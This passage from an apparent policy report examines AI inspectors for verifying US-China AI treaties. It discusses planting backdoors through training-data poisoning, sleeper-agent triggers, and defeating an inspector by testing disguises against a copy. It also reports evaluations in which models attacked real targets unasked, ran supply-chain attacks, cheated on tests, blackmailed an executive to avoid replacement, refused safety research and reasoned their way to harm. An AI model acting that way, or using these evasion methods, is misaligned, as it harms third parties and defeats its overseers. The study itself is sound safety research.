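The last row of the table assumes that the inspector flags only 30% of violations and 0.001% of innocent entries. If its misses are independent, it still has a probability of 1 − 0.7^20, or more than 99.9%, of finding at least one of the 20 violations. The other state may need only one confirmed violation. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about classifiers that monitor deployed models. A prohibited project would usually require many queries, so a classifier could miss most of them and still expose the project.

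Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would prefer a sensitive setting, even if it caused more false alarms. That makes sense if a violation might leave only one trace. If it leaves many, a less sensitive setting could catch the cheating state with much less work. But a state that has found one good disguise may use it for every violation, and the inspector may then miss them all.

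### Verification with little or no AI

The most detailed plans for verification don't depend on AI inspectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review, propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
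- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The last three layers of the RAND scheme rely on people and could start with little preparation, though their success depends on how well accomplices keep secrets. Determined states could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. One is detecting code and data designed to fool a verifier who repeats part of a job. AI code reviewers are well suited to this task, so AI might strengthen the scheme, which doesn't depend on it.

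In the simple model of two rival states, when checks caught 40% of cheating, each state had to be more than 75% sure the other would comply. Two independent layers that each caught 40% would together catch 64%, lowering that threshold to about 28%. Three would catch 78% and lower it to about 14%. Adding layers is a much easier way to improve detection than building one excellent inspector, but every layer also adds false alarms.

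*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from an Oxford research group, proposes a different arrangement, in which states would install specialised verification hardware in their data centres. They would also build a separate, shared data centre that both sides had verified and that could process secret material without revealing it. The arrangement doesn't need an AI system to make judgements, though the shared data centre would be a sensible place to run an evaluations bot.

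Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but expect them to be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after that effort.

Views differ on how soon verification could work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that the United States could not verify any Chinese commitment on AI, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). AI Frontiers maintains that inspectors could verify commitments now. The UN board reports that expert estimates for verification built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

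Part of the disagreement is about how much each side would have to reveal. AI Frontiers assumes that governments would let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover military and intelligence work that must stay secret. If governments admit inspectors, people with ordinary access can do much of the checking, and AI mainly saves them time. If the treaty has to cover work that must stay secret, governments need either new hardware or an AI inspector that can read secrets without passing them on.

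In November 2026, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses three complementary approaches. Oversight-based verification seems closest to whistleblower programmes and laboratory inspections, including those where inspectors use AI agents. Proof-based verification would presumably include cryptographic proofs and signed records. Infrastructure-based verification appears to cover chip tracking, sensors and the Oxford hardware. An evaluations bot would fall between the first two, since it exercises judgement like a human inspector but needs technical proof that nobody has replaced it. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable ones will take more research and testing.

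### The nuclear comparison

States could try remote monitoring in nuclear arms control, where the objects are easier to count. *Inspections Without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an interim agreement to preserve the central limits of New START, the last treaty restricting long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons. The two countries would resume exchanging data, not interfere with each other's satellites, and expose launchers and weapons so that the other side could count them from space.

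AI could sort the satellite images and show analysts the ones with changes. A narrow image classifier might be enough, and false alarms would be a much smaller problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, checking 1,000 launchers produces one false alarm on average, which an analyst can resolve by looking at the image. The most important step, exposing the weapons, requires political cooperation but not AI.

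If such a scheme worked, it would be evidence that satellites and image classifiers could help find large data centres or check that declared ones exist. It would be much weaker evidence that they could verify limits on training, because two data centres can look identical from above while one is used to train a forbidden model and the other to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six verification layers for AI, and as less robust than any of them.

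## Whether rival states could trust the same system

Even an AI inspector that catches most cheating is of little use to a state that thinks its rival controls the inspector. Before the United States and China could rely on the same system, each would have to believe that the system is competent, that the other side has not tampered with it, and that the program running on the day of an inspection is the one they agreed on. The threat here comes from hostile people rather than from an AI system pursuing its own aims.

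In the simple model of two rival states, suspicion of tampering raises the confidence each state needs in the other before honesty is its better choice. If *a* is the chance that state A catches state B cheating and *b* is the chance that B catches A, A does better by being honest when it is more than (1 − *a*)/(3*b* − *a*) sure that B will comply. If both chances are 80%, that threshold is only 12.5%. Now suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B can make the inspector report "pass" at B's own sites. A then expects to catch only 40% of B's cheating, while B would still catch 80% of A's, so A's threshold rises to 30%. The real effect is probably larger, because a rival that has tampered with the inspector is likely to be planning to cheat.

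### The green light problem

Nuclear arms control experts have worked on a version of this problem since the early 1990s. Under a treaty that limits warheads, inspectors need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead. A full reading of its radiation would identify it but also reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the reading, keeps it hidden and displays only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail.

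A country that owns the weapon, builds the machine that inspects it and controls the room can produce a passing result whenever it wants, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains. In an account carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, the Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser recalls that American officials once showed visiting Russian inspectors a green light as proof that weapon components were genuine. One of the Russians replied that it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

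Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe what each side needs from a radiation-measuring device. The host has to be sure that the device leaks no secrets, even when it malfunctions. The inspector has to be sure that it contains no hidden switch, and may want to take it apart to check after it has handled the host's secrets. After nearly thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both sides.

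Designers generally agreed that a simple device would be easier to trust, but most built complicated ones. One American system, developed to support talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP.

Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, a 1970s design, has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. The device works as follows:

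1. It records the gamma rays from a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a missile. This reading is the template.
2. It records about 262,000 gamma rays from the object under inspection, which takes two to three minutes.
3. It sorts them into twelve energy ranges and compares the count in each range, *M*, with the template's count, *T*.
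4. It adds up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over the twelve ranges and passes the object if the total is below an agreed threshold.

If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the object has 10,500, that range adds 25 to the total. Random variation alone would typically add about 1. Kütt and Glaser set the threshold at 100 for their demonstration and took 150 readings of a valid object and 150 of one with a weak extra source of radiation. The two sets of totals were clearly separate. The test shows that the old computer can do the arithmetic. It does not show that the computer would recognise a real warhead, because the objects were laboratory sources.

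They chose such an old processor partly because it is too limited to run an elaborate hidden program. The inspection software takes only about 4,000 bytes. It is also implausible that a chip designer in the 1970s sabotaged the processor to defeat an inspection device that nobody had imagined. The circuit is small enough that scientists can "literally check every transistor", as Kütt told Princeton Engineering.

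The argument for trusting an old processor has gaps. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to confirm either a chip's age or its circuit, and Kütt and Glaser planned to explore x-ray microscopy for this. The prototype also needs two new circuit cards, which, unlike the processor's design, don't date from before anyone had a reason to tamper with them. Somebody also has to store the template, which is itself a secret.

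### From an old chip to an old language model

Age is weaker evidence against sabotage for a language model than for a chip. If a developer published a model's weights before anyone proposed using it for a treaty, both governments can compute a digital fingerprint of those weights and confirm that nobody has changed them since. But the fingerprint can't show whether someone had tampered with the weights before publication. A saboteur also wouldn't have needed to foresee the treaty, because a password that makes a model obey whoever knows it would be useful for many other purposes. People have had reasons to want one for as long as governments and companies have used these models.

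The 6502's simplicity carries over to an old language model even less well. A model with 600 million weights is small by present standards, but it has about 140,000 weights for every transistor in the 6502. Engineers know what each of those transistors does, but nobody can say what most of the weights do. Experiments have shown that models of this size can contain hidden behaviour. The old model would also run on a modern processor, so the parties would again have to trust a chip they can't check transistor by transistor. A trusted execution environment could show which program was running, but only to a state that trusts the chip.

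One advantage of a model over a chip is that people can copy it perfectly. Each government could keep an identical copy at home and test it on its own computers for years. This would reveal a lot about the model's competence and ordinary mistakes, but might reveal nothing about a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. Trying all 10^15 possible sequences at a million a second would take about 32 years. If the trigger had four fragments, it would take about three million years.

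The AI system most like Kütt and Glaser's device is therefore a narrow classifier. The detectors that recognise training runs from a chip's power use are collections of decision trees, each a series of comparisons that a person can read. Such a classifier could plausibly run on a much simpler processor than a language model needs, though nobody appears to have tried this on hardware chosen for a treaty. Both sides would still have to trust the power recordings it learned from.

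### Four ways to share an inspector

States that wanted an AI inspector could arrange it in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Why a state might trust it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Each side runs its own inspector | It built the system that judges its rival | The rival's inspector examines its secrets, and the two verdicts may conflict |
| One neutral system | The builder has no stake in the result | Few neutral bodies could build one, and a rival might infiltrate them |
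| A jointly trained system | Its own experts watched every step | The rival's experts might have hidden something |
| A shared open-weight model | It can test a copy without asking anyone | The developer may have planted a backdoor, and the rival can practise against it |

Past arms control agreements support the first row, at least for two countries. In data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, the parties to bilateral agreements nearly always inspected each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give an example in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

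The equivalent for AI would be an American-built inspector in Chinese data centres and a Chinese-built one in American data centres. Each government could believe its own system's verdicts. The host could limit leaks, without having to understand the foreign model, by letting the inspector send out only a few fixed answers. Disputes would be harder to handle. If the American inspector reported a violation and a Chinese system reading the same records found none, neither government would have much reason to accept the other's answer.

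The historical record shows what negotiators chose but not how well their choices worked, and it covers only human inspectors, who can explain what they saw. Still, two governments that have always preferred to send their own inspectors would probably want to use their own software too.

Neutral bodies have played a larger role when one state accuses another. In the data from *Who Watches?*, institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful patron.

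Washington and Beijing could combine these approaches by routinely running their own AI inspectors and sending disputed cases to a neutral one. But a neutral body would need skilled engineers to build that system. Human inspectors at international bodies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A neutral body that couldn't afford those engineers might have to adapt an American or Chinese model, which would still contain whatever the original developer had put in it. Weaker models take less money and expertise to build, so a neutral body is more likely to be able to build its own inspector if it uses a below-frontier model.

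If rival states trained a system together, they would not need to find a neutral builder. Scher and Thiergart expect that if two countries designed an evaluations bot together, both could trust that it had no backdoor. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, is less confident about what openness can achieve. He points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people have deliberately inserted vulnerabilities into open-source software, where anyone can read the code. Even a record of every change and every team meeting might not expose a saboteur, though each additional record gives the saboteur another chance to slip up.

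His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that both parties could inspect the training data and then retrain the model on it from scratch. If the weights matched, each side would know that nobody had swapped them. But a backdoor that came from the data would reappear in the new copy, so the weights would still match.

Sharing an open-weight model is the easiest arrangement, because the two governments only have to choose one. It also gives them the least assurance about how the model was made. The developer is usually a company subject to one country's laws, and the other country would be relying on that company's honesty and security.

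### What the weaker side can check

Shulman thinks the problem would be relatively easy to solve if AI were a mature technology that every state understood. Each government could train its own AI adviser from textbook knowledge and ask it about the proposed deal. If rivals' systems reached the same conclusion, that would be evidence that the conclusion was right, just as it is when scientists of different religions arrive at the same age for the dinosaurs. The evidence is weaker if the systems learned from the same internet, since they may share errors.

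Shulman thinks the hard cases come earlier, when one country has a significant lead. The country that is behind can't properly assess the leader's model, and the leader doesn't want to hand over the weights because they are a large part of its bargaining power.

A below-frontier system would ease both difficulties. The leading country gives away little by sharing a model it has already surpassed, and the country behind may be able to train a comparable model and so understand the shared one. This is an inference from Shulman's argument, and he doesn't argue for weaker systems himself. These advantages may be a better reason for two states to choose an old model than the fear that a new one would escape their control, because even a government that dismisses the risk of misalignment would want an inspection system that its own experts can study.

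A system that is easier to inspect tends to be less capable. Russia and China can buy commercial American software and look for flaws in it, but Shulman says that finding them all is far beyond their cyber agencies. A smaller model is easier to study, but the work is still hard, and a state has to find every backdoor because a saboteur needs only one.

### How little poison it takes

People can plant a backdoor in a model by adding documents to its training data, without touching the finished weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of documents for large models as for small ones. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models very hard to poison. The team came mainly from the UK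 AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. Adding 250 of these documents worked at every model size, but adding 100 did not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, which included over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest models read.

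Gibberish is easy to notice, so someone sabotaging an AI inspector would want a subtler backdoor. Souly and colleagues also took a partly trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Similar-looking triggers usually had no effect, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would usually still have seen normal behaviour. They also poisoned the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The resulting model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and otherwise refused them. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. An inspector that reported violations faithfully until a certain phrase appeared in a log would have a similar kind of backdoor, though the experiments did not test one.

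*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against reading too much into the figure of 250. Producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending out data, and the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was far smaller than those at the frontier. The model's size is less of a limitation for a treaty inspector, because two governments that wanted a weak model might choose one of about that size.

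Poisoned documents may be easier to find in a small model's training data, although small size doesn't protect the model from the attack. If the average training document has 1,000 word fragments, the largest model learned from about 260 million documents, and a random sample of a million would have roughly a 62% chance of containing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. The smallest model learned from about 12 million documents, so a sample of the same size would contain about twenty. An auditor would still need to recognise them, and reading the sample at one document a minute would take a person about eight years of full-time work. But two states could plausibly share that work, and a narrow classifier might need so little data that they could check all of it.

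Small models could, however, be more susceptible to a slower kind of attack, in which someone plants favourable opinions in public online discussions that later become training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), when this material made up 0.1% of the text, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted answer 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a clean model. It kept about 40% of this shift after the training that turned it into an assistant, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. All these models are tiny, so the trend may not hold for larger ones. Still, a state that wanted to bias a neutral mediator could try this without hacking anyone, and a search for a secret trigger would not reveal it.

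Factors other than the number of poisoned documents also matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because the paper measured damage to ordinary performance on clean text, not the effect of a hidden trigger. But it suggests that two governments shouldn't assume there is a safe number of poisoned documents for every kind of harm.

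### Finding or disarming a backdoor

Standard safety tests can miss a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work on "sleeper agents", models trained to be helpful during evaluation but harmful in a particular context, such as when their instructions mention a certain year. An AI inspector with that kind of trigger could work perfectly throughout a trial period, then start approving everything it inspects on a preset date.

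Methods that examine a model's internal activity do better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a published sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest among its suspected triggers, which would have shown investigators where to look, but none of those phrases set off the backdoor. A government might therefore learn that something was wrong with a model without being able to prove it to the state that supplied the model.

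An intelligence agency trying to plant a backdoor can also run any published detection method on its own model and keep adjusting the backdoor until the method misses it.

The parties might try to disable a backdoor they can't find. Souly and colleagues observed that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Shulman suggests training a model further to restrict how it reacts to a trigger, or taking a majority vote among several models. If three models from different countries served as inspectors, a saboteur would have to corrupt two of them to control the result. The vote helps only if the models weren't trained on the same poisoned data, and each state would have to accept that its own model could be outvoted.

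Shulman thinks governments should fund this research whether or not they want a treaty, because they have good reason to fear that a contractor could turn a military AI system against them with a code word. That gives the United States and China each a selfish reason to develop tools they could later use together.

### A weak inspector against a strong evader

A state can defeat an AI inspector without corrupting it, by feeding it misleading material. The state may have a far more capable AI system to help prepare that material.

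Suppose an AI inspector catches 99% of the disguised training runs that its designers test it on. A state that has a copy of the inspector can prepare 1,000 disguises in private, find the ten or so that pass, and use one. The inspector then has almost no chance of catching that state, despite its 99% success rate in the laboratory. A stronger AI system makes the search faster and the disguises better.

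Publishing an AI inspector's weights reassures the inspected state but also helps it cheat. Kütt and Glaser's device has less of this problem, because an inspected state that knows exactly how the device compares two readings still has to produce an object that emits the right radiation. A language model that reads logs lacks this physical safeguard, because the state could fabricate the logs.

Scher and Thiergart lean towards secrecy in their proposal for classifiers that monitor deployed models. One country would build the classifier and the other would have to run it without seeing how it worked or what it had decided. The host could protect its own secrets without inspecting the classifier, by verifying that it could send out nothing but a short verdict. Without a copy of the classifier to test against, the host couldn't practise evading it. But the host also couldn't check whether the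 classifier was designed to accuse it falsely. Human inspectors would have to confirm each accusation, and a host that had already agreed to a secret classifier might not agree to inspectors as well.

Shulman is more hopeful that a weak system can check a strong one. Checking an argument is often easier than finding one, so a country with weaker models could require its rival's stronger model to present evidence and face cross-examination. The two sides would agree on rules that make lying hard, such as committing to a prediction before an experiment or keeping a camera on the equipment. They could test the rules by rewarding a strong model for deceiving a weaker judge. The rules would be worth using if the strong model could win by telling the truth but not by lying.

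There has been some progress on this. Shulman mentions an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write computer programs containing hidden flaws and tried different procedures for getting correct programs without letting a flaw through. The procedures helped but did not catch every flaw. A program is also a favourable case because people can run it and see what it does, whereas a state hiding a training run will try to avoid answering the question that would expose it.

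Cross-examination works best when the answers can be checked against evidence that the stronger side can't alter, such as power readings and chip counts. A less capable inspector that compares the logs with this evidence may be harder to fool than a more capable one that reads only the logs.

Even physical evidence may not be enough against a sufficiently capable opponent. In an appendix on highly capable AI, Scher and Thiergart start from a standard that security experts use for the most serious threats, an operation in which about 1,000 people spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. Few organisations can do this today. Once AI systems match human experts, a state's top-priority operation might be more like 100,000 experts working on the same problem, and operations on the 1,000-person scale could become common.

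Scher and Thiergart think many of the verification mechanisms they describe would probably fail in that world. More advanced AI could break forms of encryption that governments now trust, or find ways to make chips outside the factories under surveillance. The same progress could help inspectors, for instance with better ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities. But software would improve faster than anyone could replace security features built into chips, and a state that had agreed to freeze its inspector would not benefit from the improvements.

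The timing of an agreement therefore matters. If two states cap their AI systems while human experts can still outwit them, a frozen inspector may never face a much stronger evader. If they sign later, or if one of them already has a secret model well above the cap, the inspector starts at a disadvantage that grows whenever the evader improves. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now that would withstand superintelligent AI, so a treaty that relied on a weak inspector would also have to prevent anyone from building such AI.

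## Misalignment risk that remains in weaker systems

An AI inspector that nobody has tampered with could still act against the states that rely on it. There are two grounds for thinking it won't. It may reliably do what its users intend, or it may lack the skill or access to cause harm. Keeping a system below the frontier supports only the second, and an old model may well be more prone to misbehave than a new one.

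The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for "inability" arguments in November 2024, to help developers argue that a system lacks the skills for offensive hacking. Two years later, AISI ran a test that produced the kind of evidence such an argument needs. It built a simulated company network with strong defences, called Zero Energy, and told AI models to take control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The network had no human defenders to stop GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed because it lacked the skill.

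However, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, at least half of Astra's successes would have looked like failures. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human help could improve a model's results. A claim that a model can't do a task, like the label "less capable", therefore holds only for a stated running time and amount of help.

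A less capable system can still attempt harm. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't get into a well-defended network, but in another AISI test it attacked outsiders' software in about 6% of runs, although nobody had asked it to.

The chance that a system does harm in a single use is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a system tried 6% of the time and succeeded in 1% of its attempts, it would do harm in about 6 of every 10,000 uses. Lower capability makes hard actions, such as hacking or escaping from a data centre, much less likely to succeed. But the simplest way an AI inspector could betray one of its users is to report "pass" when the answer is "fail", and any model that can do the inspection can also misreport the result.

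### One missing offer, four causes

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators share an AI mediator, and its summary of a long session leaves out China's offer to admit inspectors to two more data centres. The American delegation never learns of the offer. Any of four failures could explain the omission.

| Failure | Why the offer is missing | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The offer was in a footnote on page 212, and the system overlooked it | Run the summary again with the documents in a different order |
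| Flattery | An American official had told the system that China never concedes anything, and the summary agrees with him | Remove the official's remark |
| Bias towards a country or developer | The system learned to discount Chinese offers, or to favour rules that suit the company that built it | Swap the names of the countries or companies |
| Deliberate deception | The system has an aim that a quick deal would frustrate, so it hides the offer | No simple test, because the system may behave well when it suspects one |

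A less capable AI system is more likely to make ordinary errors and less able to sustain a deception. Limiting capability has no obvious effect on flattery or bias, which depend on what the model learned and whom its developers trained it to please.

Users can reduce some flattery by changing how they phrase their input. *Ask Don't Tell*, an April 2026 paper from AISI, reports that phrasing affects how much a model flatters its users. An official should ask the mediator what China offered, rather than say that China offered nothing and invite the mediator to agree. Bias is harder to identify, because even an unbiased adviser would give different countries different advice.

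Real misbehaviour doesn't always fit one row of the table. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found that in 10 of those runs AI agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

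Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated that incident in a simulation to find out whether it was an honest mistake. They repeatedly edited the notes that Mythos 5 was working from, adding evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real, but it attacked just as often. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the notes also included an instruction not to. Its bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let it continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. They suspect that its training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they had little information about that training.

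An AI mediator tasked with securing an agreement might similarly conclude, on thin evidence, that the parties had settled a clause they were still disputing. Asking it beforehand whether it would misreport a negotiation would reveal little. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

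The most direct comparison comes from AISI's tests of unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people use. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. The researchers counted how often a model attacked software unrelated to the exercise.

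GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such activity, so these figures describe the models rather than the products OpenAI sells.

This result gives limited support for using weaker systems, because GPT-5.6 Sol is weak only by comparison with Astra. AISI was still testing Sol as a frontier model in July 2026, so the result provides little evidence about a model two or three years behind.

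In November, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models, along with the main reason that appeared in each model's reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
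| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5, the older model, mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often if it had better tools or an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. If two governments chose GPT-5.5 as their inspector because of its score, they would be relying on its limited ability to attack, and might mistake that for good intent.

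Capability doesn't explain the table very well. Mythos 5.1 came after Mythos 5 but attacked about 200 times less often, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour without making a model weaker. However, the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

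GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely for that reason. GPT-5.6 Sol said this in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%. Less capable models are easier to test because they rarely notice a simulation, so their failures in testing are more likely to be the ones users would see.

Other evidence is mixed. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models tested, cheated least, at 7.8%. In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open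 Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of these simulations, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times over 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI was testing its own product, but a treaty inspector's daily work would probably resemble these office tasks more than the cybersecurity tests.

Older models have mixed records too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes tests of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. AISI found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but the two Claude models often refused to do the research. A model that refused to carry out an inspection would do no direct harm, but the governments would need another way to check the site.

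In June 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers by giving them access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rates don't predict ordinary behaviour. But all three models were capable of choosing to harm the people they worked for, and all three are now well behind the frontier. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fairly cheap, fast model even when it was new.

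### Retraining a weaker model

A government that wanted to use a weak model for treaty work would probably train it further on that work, since the Habermas Machine's success depended on such training. But training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment? (2026)* describes the effect as broad but uneven, because the model may give an alarming answer to one question and a normal answer to the next.

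*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit? (2026)* tested three models, one narrowly trained in medicine, one in finance and one in sports. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the finance model 34.5%.

Smaller models may be less susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and it was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and severity of misalignment was 0.67. Twelve models are too few to establish a safe size, but this is some of the better evidence that a smaller system could behave more safely as well as having less dangerous abilities.

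In the same research, the models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the task. Governments could therefore test for misalignment at several points during training instead of only at the end. It is probably also safer to train the inspector to recognise disguised training runs than to invent them, though no experiment appears to have compared the two.

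### Advice that steers the reader

An AI mediator with no tools can still influence the people who read its output. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) measured how strong that influence can be. The study, by researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. An AI system or a human tried to change people's minds on British policy questions and, in one experiment, to persuade them to give money to charity.

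The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the charity experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

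The models included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which were no longer at the frontier when the study appeared. A below-frontier mediator could plausibly be very persuasive too.

Readers were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that it had made things up was only 0.05. Its persuasiveness depended on how many checkable claims it made, true or false. An AI mediator could therefore steer a delegation without lying, by giving twelve good reasons to accept one clause and two to accept its rival. The delegation might see nothing wrong, because each reason would hold up when checked. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying these systems could sway a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Each of two rival governments would have the same worry about any mediator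 built in the other's country.

When the AI systems were limited to about 55 words a message and had to reply at human speed, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. States could easily impose the same limits on an AI mediator, and the limits would work whether its bias was deliberate or accidental. The mediator would still be about as persuasive as a very good human advocate.

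The AI systems' average effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months in the conversations that the researchers followed up. Months of review before ratification would therefore give both governments time to think again, but a negotiator who conceded a clause on the day of the conversation might find it hard to take back. Diplomats may also be harder to persuade than paid survey participants, because they have instructions from their governments and their colleagues will question any change of position. The models in the study had also been instructed to persuade people, which a mediator should not try to do.

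### Two inspectors with the same blind spot

Adding a second AI inspector seems an easy way to catch violations the first one misses. If each inspector misses 10% of violations and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of violations.

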